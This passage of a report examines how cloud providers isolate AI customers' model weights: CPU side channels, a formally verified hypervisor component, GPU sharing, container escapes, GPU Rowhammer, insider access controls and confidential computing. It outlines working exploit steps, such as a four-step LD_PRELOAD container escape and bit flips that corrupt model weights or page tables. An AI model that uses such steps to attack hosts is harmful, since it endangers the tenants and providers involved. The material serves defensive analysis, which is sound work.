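Google paid the researchers $151,515, the top reward in its cloud bug programme. SecurityWeek reports that Google had never paid the top reward before. The researchers wrote a patch for the gadget, which Linux adopted and AWS and Google installed. The patch closes one route of attack, but nobody has a reliable way to find every half-Spectre gadget, as Google's search in 2020 had already shown, and programmers keep adding new ones.

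Google's broader fix is Address Space Isolation, which it switched on for its L1TF-affected processors after learning of the attack. The hypervisor normally runs with a reduced set of page tables that leaves out sensitive data. When it needs that data, it switches to the full set and only then applies the slow defences. Weisse, Shahid and colleagues had proposed this at Google in *Address Space Isolation (ASI)* because they considered the existing defences either too slow or incomplete. It is hard to decide which data counts as sensitive. The hypervisor must always keep some of its own data mapped, and an attacker could still read that data.

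The researchers used single-customer servers so they couldn't accidentally read a stranger's data. Both companies confirmed that these servers have the same hardware and software as shared ones and differ only in which virtual machines the provider places on them. The attack should therefore work equally well on a shared server once the attacker is on it.

An attacker who would accept any customer's keys can rent a virtual machine and target whoever shares its host. An attacker who wants a particular AI company's keys has to keep renting until the provider happens to place them both on the same host, and the test gives no estimate of how long that would take or how much it would cost. They will never share a host if the company reserves whole servers, which AWS offers as an option, or if its virtual machines are large enough to fill them.

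The number of affected servers is also unknown. Hertogh and colleagues used published specifications to identify server types that might have vulnerable processors, and counted 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based general-purpose types and 4 of Google's 20 Intel-based types. Newer chips don't have L1TF, but researchers found comparable leaks in Intel processors in 2019 and 2023 and in AMD processors in 2025. L1TF is therefore not the only reason to keep guests' memory unmapped.

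### A hypervisor component with a mathematical proof

L1TF Reloaded depended on a defect in the processor. A hypervisor can also fail because of an ordinary programming mistake, such as giving one tenant a page of memory that still belongs to another. AWS addresses such mistakes with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which it announced in December 2025 and has since made standard on virtual machines that use Graviton5, its latest general-purpose processor.

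The engine is a separation kernel, a term that the computer scientist John Rushby coined in 1981 for a minimal component that keeps the parts of a system apart and does nothing else. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the Nitro hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, where to put them and when to run them, but can no longer access their memory. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting. Mulligan (2025) writes in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the second-stage translation tables. A bug in the much larger hypervisor should therefore no longer be enough to expose a tenant.

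AWS kept the engine small so that it could prove properties of its behaviour. A proof covers every input a program might receive, provided that its assumptions hold, whereas testing can try only some of them. The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted subset of the programming language Rust and described its intended behaviour in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines at the announcement, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in 2026. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop can check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour.

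Part of the proof concerns correct behaviour. Each operation has a contract that lists what must be true before it starts and what will be true when it ends. For example, a virtual processor that requests to be switched on must already be running, so the contract requires the engine to return an error and change nothing else. The proof shows that the code always finishes and meets its contract, so it never crashes and never reads or writes outside the memory it should. This rules out a large class of common security bugs.

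Confidentiality needs another kind of argument, called noninterference. Amazon Science illustrates it with two simple machines, each with one public and one private register. Both public registers hold 0, while one private register holds 0 and the other holds 1. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. If both machines then run the instruction "if the private register is 1, set the public register to 1", the public registers become 0 and 1, and the observer can tell what each private register held. AWS's proof shows that no verified operation of the engine leaks a guest's private state in this way, except for information that the design deliberately releases. A further proof covers integrity by showing that an operation on one virtual machine never changes the private state of another.

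### What the proof leaves out

The proof so far covers only part of the Nitro Isolation Engine and none of the rest of the hypervisor, although AWS describes Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, says it covers only the hypercalls that start, run and tear down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues add power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults. They list managing PCI devices as future work, and servers usually attach accelerators as PCI devices.

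The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler translates the code correctly and that the hardware behaves as specified. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, so they could check whether the specification means what customers think it means. Experience with seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of similar size, gives some reason to expect good results from the method, as its developers have observed no bugs in the parts they verified.

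A proof of correct behaviour or memory safety probably wouldn't have caught L1TF Reloaded, because the KVM gadget has no bug by the usual standards. The code checks the index before using it, and according to the processor's documented rules, the out-of-bounds read never happens.

The confidentiality proof has a similar gap if its model leaves out the caches. Suppose each of the two machines in Amazon's example also has a cache, and an instruction transiently loads the private value into it. The public registers still match afterwards, so the machines count as indistinguishable even though an attacker with a timer could tell them apart. AWS's public summaries of the proof don't mention caches or timing. Chong and colleagues call their definition of an observer "expansive", but even a model with caches would have to include L1TF itself to cover it. A proof that assumes correct hardware excludes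 L1TF, because the flaw is a departure from how Intel's processors are supposed to work.

Graviton5 machines are safe from this attack because they don't use Intel processors. Graviton cores also run one thread each, so the attacker would have no second thread from which to read the cache.

The engine's design could still help against a similar flaw in another chip. A half-Spectre gadget in the hypervisor should be unable to load guest memory, much as on the C5 servers. A gadget inside the engine would be more dangerous, because the engine must be able to access guests' memory, at least to wipe it before another customer gets it. The engine is small, so there are fewer places for such a gadget, but the published proofs don't rule one out.

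## Does that isolation extend to GPUs and their networks?

Second-stage translation limits what a virtual machine's processors can read, but an AI workload does most of its computing on accelerators such as GPUs. A GPU has its own memory, page tables and management processor. It can also read and write the server's main memory without going through the main processors, which is called direct memory access (DMA).

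Unrestricted DMA would let a tenant use a GPU to read everyone else's memory. To prevent this, servers have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates addresses for devices much as the second-stage tables do for virtual machines. When the hypervisor assigns a GPU to tenant A, it configures the IOMMU so the GPU can reach only A's memory.

The GPU also has to isolate the programs running on it from each other. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA does this. The driver runs with full privileges in the operating system and writes separate page tables for each program in the GPU's own memory. A small processor on the card runs trusted firmware that starts and configures the rest of the card. NVIDIA publishes source code for the driver's privileged part, but the software above it is proprietary. Even with that code, the researchers had to modify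 the driver and dump its page tables to learn where it stored them. Outsiders can examine much less of NVIDIA's system than of an open-source hypervisor such as KVM.

### Ways of sharing a GPU

Providers rent out accelerators in several ways. In this table, each row adds to what the tenants in the rows above it already share.

| Arrangement | What tenants share |
|---|---|
| One tenant has a whole server or cluster | The control plane, and often the network between servers |
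| One virtual machine has a whole GPU | The host's hypervisor and main memory, and sometimes the links between its GPUs |
| Hardware divides one GPU between tenants | The card's management processor and firmware, its connection to the host and usually a driver on the host |
| Containers on one host take turns on a GPU | The operating system kernel and the GPU's memory chips |

When a virtual machine has a whole GPU, the driver runs in the customer's operating system. A customer who exploits a driver bug gains control of a virtual machine they already administer.

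NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions a GPU in hardware. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) explains that MIG divides the card's memory by channel, so different users' data never sits in the same bank of a memory chip. Time-sharing does not separate users' data this way. Programs take turns on the GPU, by default for 250 milliseconds each with one common scheduler, and their data can stay in memory while they wait.

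A container is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes, but it shares an operating system kernel with the other containers on its host. Containers start faster and waste less hardware than virtual machines, which makes them attractive to services that run many customers' small models. The largest models need all the GPUs in many servers, so the companies that run them are much more likely to get whole servers to themselves.

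### What the last customer leaves behind

Before a GPU goes to another customer, the provider has to clear its memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that recovered rendered images and machine-learning model outputs from leftover GPU memory. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) states that AWS enforces confidentiality across its AI accelerators by design, but it doesn't describe how AWS wipes them or checks their firmware between customers.

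Wiping memory isn't enough, because a GPU also has permanent storage. In the GPUThor experiments, the researchers rewrote part of that storage, the InfoROM, on their own machine to stop the card from retiring damaged memory rows. A provider that gives a customer full control of a GPU has to block such changes or undo them afterwards, as the Nitro Security Chip does for firmware on the main board. A root of trust inside the accelerator, such as Caliptra, can help by checking the firmware each time the card starts.

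Some damage can outlast a reset. Each memory bank on the card used in GPUThor has eight spare rows to replace faulty ones. The researchers used up a bank's spares within 18 hours by causing repeated errors. Weak rows then stayed in use even after resets and reboots. A malicious customer could in principle leave a card in this state for the next customer, unless the provider checks the card's error records.

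### Two escapes from containers

A container can't use a GPU until software on the host connects it to NVIDIA's driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this, and part of it runs as root, with unrestricted control of the operating system. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz had been investigating whether customers of a shared AI service could reach one another's models and prompts through the GPU itself. They put that work aside when they saw how many ways there might be to escape a container through the toolkit.

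In 2024 they found CVE-2024-0132. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) classifies it as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, which means an attacker can change something after a program checks it and before the program uses it. The attacker could use this flaw to reach the host's files and run code on the host. The host first had to run a container image made by the attacker, but many AI hosting services routinely run customers' images.

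*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) presented an escape from a container at the cloud company DigitalOcean. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, similar flaws had given Wiz researchers access to sensitive customer data at DigitalOcean and at Replicate, a service that runs AI models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2, and Wiz withheld the details for an extended period so that cloud providers could update.

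Wiz's team found another escape in 2025, CVE-2025-23266, which worked in four steps:

1. The attacker builds a container image that includes a malicious library. The image also sets LD_PRELOAD, a Linux variable that makes a program load a chosen library when it starts.
2. The service starts the container, and the toolkit runs a helper program on the host as root.
3. The helper takes its variables from the image and starts in the container's own folder, so it finds the malicious library and loads it.
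4. The attacker's code now runs as root on the host.

The file defining the image needed only three lines. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, though only in one mode for versions before 1.17.5. NVIDIA received the report on 17 May 2025 through the Pwn2Own hacking contest and published its security bulletin on 15 July. The flaw's public record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), includes a CISA assessment from 18 July that lists no known exploitation.

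Wiz called the flaw a systemic risk because managed AI services at all the major cloud providers use the toolkit. But neither flaw breaks through a hypervisor, so an attacker who escapes a container becomes root only on the virtual machine that runs it. The attacker can then reach other customers' containers only if the provider runs them in the same virtual machine. Wiz advises services to put at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, around containers.

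### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. Opening one row rapidly and repeatedly makes charge leak from the rows beside it until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. To counter it, chips refresh all rows regularly and give extra refreshes to the neighbours of rows that programs open unusually often.

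GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU with its own memory. It targeted an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card that some clouds also rent out. The card's GDDR6 memory appeared to track at most 16 suspicious rows per bank. When the researchers spread their accesses over 17 or more rows, some rows escaped the extra refreshes meant to prevent bit flips. The researchers flipped eight bits in the four banks they tested.

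One flipped bit can ruin a model. The models in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction. The size of an ordinary weight is 2^(E−15) × (1 + fraction). Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to E and so multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which is large enough to overwhelm much of what the model computes.

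Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models. A single flip of this kind cut their average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. ResNet50, the most accurate, fell from 80% to 0.02% in the worst case. The researchers made 50 attempts per model, in about half an hour, but eight attempts achieved nearly the full effect. Flips in the fraction bits barely reduced accuracy.

This attack works only if the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU and their data is in the same memory bank. The software that allocates memory must also quickly reuse what the attacker releases, so that the victim's weights land on the weak spot. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors, must be off. AWS and Google both let customers turn it off, and customers often have a reason to, because ECC slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%.

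### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

GPUBreach uses the same weakness to change the GPU's page tables. The attacking program places one of its own page tables on a weak row of memory and flips a bit in that table, so that the altered entry points to another of its page tables. The program can then edit the second table to map any part of the GPU's memory and read or change it. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys and a language model's weights this way.

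The attackers then took over the host, even with its IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some areas of main memory that the driver reads. They wrote false values there, and the driver relied on those values and wrote outside its own buffers, which eventually gave the attackers root access. The attack still required ECC to be off, but Lin and colleagues had seen two unnamed cloud providers offering A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

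NVIDIA's main recommended defence was to turn ECC on, but GPUThor showed that this isn't enough on the A6000. Earlier attacks opened the rows next to the target no more often than the decoy rows that keep the chip's tracker busy. GPUThor opens the target's neighbours more often and uses the decoys mainly just before the chip selects which rows to refresh. With ECC off, it produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

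This many bit flips defeat ECC because some of them fall close together. The card appears to use one byte of check data for every 16 bytes. This can repair one wrong bit and detect two, but three wrong bits can look like a single error in a fourth bit. The card then changes that fourth bit, which was correct, and continues with corrupted data. When the card detects two wrong bits, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop every program, and an attacker can use the corrupted page table during that time.

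With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 detected errors and one undetected triple error in four banks. Both kinds of error led to root access on the host, but exploiting the detected errors required the IOMMU to be off. The attack took four days of preparation and less than two minutes to carry out.

The root exploits take over the operating system that runs the GPU driver. When one virtual machine has the whole GPU, that operating system is the customer's own, so the hypervisor and IOMMU should contain the damage. This is an inference, because the researchers demonstrated the exploits on a GPU connected directly to its host. Virtual machines would be less protected from each other if they took turns on one GPU, since their data could still be in neighbouring memory rows. MIG and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which assigns whole GPUs to one protected virtual machine, both prevent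 different customers' data from sharing a memory bank.

The largest AI companies have less reason to worry about these attacks than someone renting time on a workstation card. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 use a different kind of memory, HBM, and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor flipped any bits in the HBM they tested. HBM may still be vulnerable, because its chips have built-in error correction that could hide single flips, and NVIDIA's notice suggests that GPUs of several generations up to Blackwell may be affected.

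Before GPUThor's release, Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer attacks outside research. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the exploit code becomes public on 15 November 2026. OSG (2026), a research-computing network, warns its members that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem and tells them to deal with shared GPUs first.

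### The networks between accelerators

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so many GPUs each hold a part and constantly exchange intermediate results. NVLink connects NVIDIA GPUs directly within a server or a rack. InfiniBand connects servers and supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's processor or operating system. RDMA is fast because it skips the software that would normally handle requests, but that software could also have inspected them. An earlier attack called ThrowHammer used a network connection to carry out Rowhammer on another machine.

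The machines in one tenant's cluster have to trust one another, but a provider with several tenants on the same fabric has to divide it to keep them apart. On InfiniBand, central management software gives each port a set of partition keys, and two ports can exchange data only if they share a key. An attacker who took over that software could add their own machine to a victim's partition.

That software has its own flaws. In August 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) listed vulnerabilities in Unified Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's management software for InfiniBand. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) covers fixes to the software for InfiniBand switches and GB300, NVIDIA's rack-sized AI system. An attacker would still need to reach these systems, which a well-run provider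 keeps on a network that tenants can't use.

Partitioning also doesn't protect data in transit from someone who taps a cable or controls a switch, because only encryption can do that. Google's offload processors encrypt ordinary network traffic, but data on NVLink moves between GPUs without passing through them. In claiming confidentiality on AWS's accelerators, Wilson doesn't say whether AWS encrypts the traffic between them. Thiergart and colleagues' draft requirements for SL5 include encryption between accelerators and memory isolation that the accelerator enforces by itself. They say today's commercial accelerators vary but still fall short of these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the server's main processor.

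### Whether the proofs cover accelerators

AWS's formally verified isolation doesn't appear to cover any accelerator machines yet. The proofs still exclude PCI devices such as GPUs, and Wilson presented the Nitro Isolation Engine in 2026 without naming any accelerator machine that uses it.

Extending the proof to PCI devices could show that the hypervisor always assigns a GPU to the right tenant and correctly limits the GPU's access to main memory. The extended proof wouldn't cover the GPU's firmware or the page tables in GPU memory. Rowhammer also breaks the proof's assumption that the hardware behaves as specified.

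## Can the provider's own staff reach a customer's data?

Hypervisors and IOMMUs keep tenants out of one another's memory, but the provider's engineers maintain both, and some of their work is hard to do without seeing customer data. Google (2019) said that its staff and services sometimes need user data to fulfil contracts, for example when a customer asks for support. Limiting what any one employee can do helps protect against rogue staff and outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials.

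A provider can give its staff no way to reach customer data, as AWS says it does on its Nitro hosts, or it can keep a way in and require checks before staff can use it, as Google and Microsoft do. To compare the two approaches, suppose a tenant's virtual machine keeps losing its connection to the disk that holds its model weights, and an engineer has to find out why.

### AWS: nowhere to log in

On an ordinary server, an administrator can log in, look at the running programs and copy memory for later study. AWS says nobody, including staff with the highest privileges, can log in to a Nitro host, read a virtual machine's memory or read customer data on encrypted disks. Operators can only send requests from a fixed list of administrative commands.

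An engineer fixing a disk fault first needs a token, a credential that expires quickly and works only on particular machines. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of NCC Group's Nitro review, describes how AWS limits these tokens. Each operator has a quota on how many resources they can affect in a given period, so a rogue operator can't send commands to the whole fleet. The host independently checks the operator's permission before it acts, and AWS logs every request, including those it refuses.

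None of the commands can run arbitrary code, install a one-off patch on a single host or move a customer's data to another machine. The design has no emergency override either. Redford and Kuan liken the damage a malicious operator could cause to that of a small hardware failure, in which some customers lose service.

If the commands don't reveal the cause of the fault, AWS has to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the problem on separate debugging hardware. AWS admits that this is less convenient and says it therefore has to test its software more thoroughly before release.

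### What NCC Group checked

NCC Group assessed and accepted seven claims: staff can't log in to hosts, administrative commands can't reach customer content, staff can't read encrypted disks, staff can't read encrypted network traffic, every command requires permission, AWS logs every command, and hosts run only signed software from an authorised deployment service. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes NCC Group's conclusion that "as a matter of design" it found no gaps that would compromise these claims.

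The words "as a matter of design" are an important limit. The reviewers interviewed several senior Nitro engineers and read internal documents, one partly redacted, on an AWS system. They did no hands-on testing and didn't examine how AWS had built individual components. Redford and Kuan say they can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the production machines follow the design.

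The review also left out the hypervisor, the Nitro cards with their firmware and software, physical security and any general assessment of EC2's control services. Tenants depend on those services as much as on the host. The review is good evidence that AWS didn't design a way for its operators to reach customer data, but much weaker evidence that no one inside AWS could find another way to reach it.

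The claims about stored data cover only a host's local storage and encrypted disk volumes. Customers can choose unencrypted volumes, and none of the seven claims mentions AWS's separate object storage service, where companies often keep large files such as model weights.

In a newer NCC Group review, Natesan and Leadbeater (2025) examined whether AWS staff can reach customer content in a different service, Amazon EKS, which runs customers' containers using the open-source system Kubernetes. AWS quotes their finding of "no architectural gaps that would directly compromise" its claims. NCC Group doesn't appear to have repeated the Nitro review, so that review predates the Nitro Isolation Engine and all other changes AWS has made to its hosts since early 2023.

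### Google and Microsoft: checks on the way in

Google uses a system called Borg to run the programs behind its services, including the services that host customers' virtual machines. Each program runs under a service identity, a cryptographic login for software, which determines what the program can read from other services. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* says that only the employees responsible for a service, usually its reliability engineers, can start or change programs under its identity.

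An engineer who investigates the lost disk at Google has a personal identity too, and the storage service can refuse requests made under it. Google offers debugging commands that don't expose sensitive data. For certain sensitive actions, a second authorised engineer has to approve the request (multi-party authorisation). If the engineer needs the customer's own data, a customer who uses Google's Access Approval feature must agree first. Google Cloud also offers customers logs of its staff's access and the reasons for it.

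Suppose the engineer traces the fault to a bug in Google's storage software. The repair then follows these steps:

1. The engineer writes a fix, and at least one other engineer reviews it. The owners of that system have to approve the change.
2. An isolated build system turns the source code into a program. It also signs a provenance record, which lists the sources, the build settings and a hash of the finished program.
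3. An engineer asks Borg to run the new program. Borg's central controller checks the program and its configuration against the policy for that service.
4. If they pass, the controller issues the certificate that the program needs to identify itself to other services. If they fail, the program doesn't start.
5. At least once a day, another process looks for running programs that no longer meet their policy and alerts the owners.

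A dishonest engineer could write a version of the service that also copies customers' disks. If the engineer built it privately and tried to deploy it, the check in step 3 would block it because no record links it to submitted source code, even if the engineer normally has the right to deploy that service. The engineer couldn't easily get around the check by weakening the policy, because a policy change is a code change that somebody else must review.

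Microsoft engineers have no permanent rights to production systems. They request access for a limited time when a job requires it, an approach called just-in-time access, and work from locked-down computers used only for administration. A feature called Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or refuse a support engineer's request to see its data. In the disk example, the engineer would get only temporary access to the affected system. Stolen credentials are therefore useful for less time, but while access lasts, whoever has it can do anything the temporary role allows.

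### Who can change the code that enforces the rule?

AWS still has to update the firmware and hypervisor on its hosts, and an update could in principle add the operator login that the current version lacks. Removing operator logins therefore shifts power to the people who write, approve, sign and deploy those updates.

Signing stops anyone from swapping an update after approval, but it doesn't help if the approved code was malicious to begin with, so providers also require review by another person. A made-up example shows how much this can help. Suppose 200 engineers can change the hypervisor, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly working for an attacker. The chance that at least one of them does is

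1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

If a malicious author also needs a malicious reviewer, the attacker needs at least two people. The chance of that is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − (200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹) ≈ 1.7%.

The second signature cuts the risk about tenfold here, assuming that the engineers' loyalties are independent and that an honest reviewer always recognises malicious code. But a state that can plant one employee may well plant two, and an attacker would disguise the code as an ordinary mistake.

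At AWS, staff can't put code directly on hosts. Redford and Kuan conclude that even a malicious person with a Nitro developer's access couldn't insert unauthorised functions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from interviews and documents. They support it partly by noting that the people with authority have incentives to prevent this, but an employee paid or threatened by a foreign intelligence service has other incentives.

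Google publishes more about the exceptions to its rules. In an emergency, a developer can override the check and run code that nobody has reviewed. The developer has to give a reason, and the system keeps a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. This makes an override difficult to hide, but the code is already running by the time anyone reads the alert. Some services can also opt out of blocking if they justify it, and Google often can't review every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses.

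Google also exempts some machine-learning code from review, because developers change it too often for someone to check every version before it runs. Google uses "alternative controls" instead, which it doesn't describe. The exemption probably matters more for Google's own models than for its customers' models, because Google doesn't review customers' code anyway. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) indicate that Google still relies on the same basic system.

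In April 2025, Microsoft reported under its company-wide Secure Future Initiative that 81% of its production code branches required proof of presence, a login check that a real person is making the change. The figure suggests that some code still lacked this protection. The check stops someone who has only a stolen password from altering the code, but it doesn't establish whether a change is safe.

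All these controls restrain individual employees, but they can't restrain the provider itself if its management decides to change the rule or a government orders it to. Redford and Kuan state that their findings give no assurance about later changes, whether AWS makes them voluntarily or under compulsion. A customer worried about such changes needs to encrypt its data so that the provider can't read it either.

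### A second person who couldn't judge the work

In July 2025 the US investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. These systems held data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft depends on a global workforce, so it arranged for Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to supervise engineers who weren't allowed access themselves.

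For a job like the disk repair, the engineer in China filed a ticket, and an escort in the United States picked it up. They met on a video call, where the engineer briefly described the task and sent the commands. The escort pasted the commands into the government system, often after little inspection.

Microsoft's escort arrangement is nominally a two-person rule in which only the cleared person touches the system, but many escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. ProPublica's *How Microsoft's "Little Workaround" Created a Major Pentagon Threat* describes a job advertisement from Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, that offered $18 to $28 an hour and required a security clearance but listed most technical skills as "nice to have". The contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting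 that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, made the same point. He said that if an engineer supplied a harmful script called "fix_servers.sh", the escorts would have no idea it was harmful. He thought the arrangement still provided a recording and a witness, and that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the idea, pointed to audit logs and other safeguards and called the remaining risk minimal.

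Microsoft said that its overseas staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that escorts received specific training. It also cited automated code checks and an internal review called Lockbox. A Microsoft employee in the United States carries out that review, whereas Customer Lockbox lets the customer approve access.

Nobody has publicly shown that an escorted engineer attacked or spied on a US system. But the arrangement would have given a spy an excellent opportunity, because Microsoft gave the authority to run commands to escorts who lacked the knowledge to judge them. Logs are only useful if someone who understands the commands reviews them. Google's code review avoids this problem, at least in principle, because the people who own a system have to approve changes to it. A Nitro host has no command line where an escort could paste an engineer's commands.

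The case also shows that an outside assessment can miss what the provider leaves out. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted to the Defense Department in February 2025. The plan mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel" but not foreign engineers or China, and the department's IT agency accepted it. Microsoft had also hired and paid Kratos, the company that assessed its controls, as the government's process allows. Kratos strongly denied that clients could buy a favourable result. AWS likewise commissioned NCC Group, whose reviewers relied on AWS's account of Nitro. Nothing suggests that AWS withheld anything, but this kind of review would have trouble detecting an omission.

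### What changed afterwards

Three days after the first report, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based teams to support the Defense Department's cloud, according to ProPublica. It soon promised similar steps for its Government Community Cloud, where ProPublica had found the same practice in work for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft wouldn't say whether engineers in other countries would take over or whether it would keep using escorts. AWS said it used no staff in China to support federal contracts, and Google's public-sector business said it had no escort programme.

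In September 2025 the Pentagon limited work on its cloud systems to people from "non-adversarial countries". ProPublica reports that escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they supervise, and that providers must log each command along with the identities and countries of origin of the escort and the engineer. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that in December a defence law required the Pentagon to bar people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to those systems. By then the Pentagon had opened an investigation into whether the China-based engineers had compromised national security, but it didn't respond when ProPublica asked about the investigation's status.

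The nationality ban makes it harder for four governments to pressure an engineer. The requirement for qualified escorts deals more directly with the original weakness, because a malicious or coerced engineer could be in any country. Both rules protect only the Pentagon's systems. An AI company that rents ordinary cloud capacity gets neither protection unless its provider applies the rules voluntarily or the company negotiates them into its contract.

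## Can a customer keep model weights secret from the provider?

To keep weights secret from the provider, a customer has to make them unreadable on the provider's machines even while the model is running. Homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation can compute on encrypted data, but Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls such techniques expensive and esoteric.

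Confidential computing is the more practical option. It runs the workload inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the host's operating system and hypervisor aren't supposed to be able to read. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine this way. Schneier explains that with a TEE, the provider runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

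### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose an AI company encrypts its weights on its own premises and uploads only the encrypted file. The decryption key stays with a key service, a program on a machine that the company controls. The table shows how the weights get from the uploaded file to a GPU. The GPU steps come mainly from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's H100.

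| Step | What happens | What the host can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The virtual machine starts | The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host never has, and measures the software it loads | The start-up software, which should contain no secrets, and the amount of memory |
| 2. The GPU starts in confidential mode | The GPU checks its firmware, closes a region of its memory to the host and agrees on a shared secret with the driver in the virtual machine | The exchange of messages, but not the secret |
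| 3. Both chips attest | The processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine, and the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and settings | Possibly the reports, which the host shouldn't be able to forge |
| 4. The key service decides | If both reports pass, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this virtual machine can open it | An encrypted message |
| 5. The weights load | The virtual machine decrypts the file, encrypts the data again for the GPU and puts it in a shared buffer, from which the GPU collects and decrypts it | Encrypted data, its size and the time of each transfer |
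| 6. The model answers users | Prompts and answers travel over connections that end inside the virtual machine | Traffic patterns, power use and some details of the commands sent to the GPU |

For step 4, the virtual machine can generate a new key pair and have the processor include the public key in its signed report. The service encrypts its reply with that key, so a host that copies the reply can't decrypt it.

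The GPU check follows the usual attestation exchange, with a chain of five certificates and up to 64 measurements. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a tampered driver might supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service that all the certificates are still valid. If the GPU passes, the user can switch it to its ready state.

All this protects the weights from the provider only if the provider can't get the key some other way. If the company stored the key in the provider's key management service, the provider might be able to release it without attacking the TEE.

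### What stays unencrypted

Hopper, the GPU generation that includes the H100, was NVIDIA's first to support confidential computing. It encrypts data traveling between the processor and the GPU. Data in the GPU's own memory has to be readable to the GPU, so a barrier inside the GPU blocks the host from accessing it.

Gu and colleagues tested part of this barrier by reading the whole 16 MB address range through which a host normally controls an H100. Without confidential mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a value other than zero or an error. With confidential mode on, only 0.02% (1,042 fields) did. NVIDIA hasn't documented what each of those fields does, and the researchers asked the company why the fields need to stay accessible.

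The researchers also found that the command channel encrypts commands but leaves most of their metadata readable. A malicious host could track the progress of commands, and it might be able to repeat, drop or reorder them by changing the metadata. The time taken by large transfers also reveals something about their size. None of the reported leaks included model weights, but the researchers couldn't assess the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running general programs on GPUs, because much of its software is proprietary.

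Their test machine could use only one GPU in confidential mode. Blackwell, the next generation, can protect a virtual machine with eight GPUs and encrypt the NVLink connections between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, which is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' explanation that a GPU needs readable data in its memory to compute.

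Models that span several servers are harder to protect. In confidential mode, a Blackwell GPU can't exchange data directly with a network card, so the data must pass through the CPUs and their encrypted buffers. A standard called TDISP would let a virtual machine admit both devices to its protected area so they could exchange data directly, but Asad and Grunseid say their system didn't support it yet. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its next platform, Vera Rubin, would extend confidential computing across the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections of a whole rack.

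### The cost in speed

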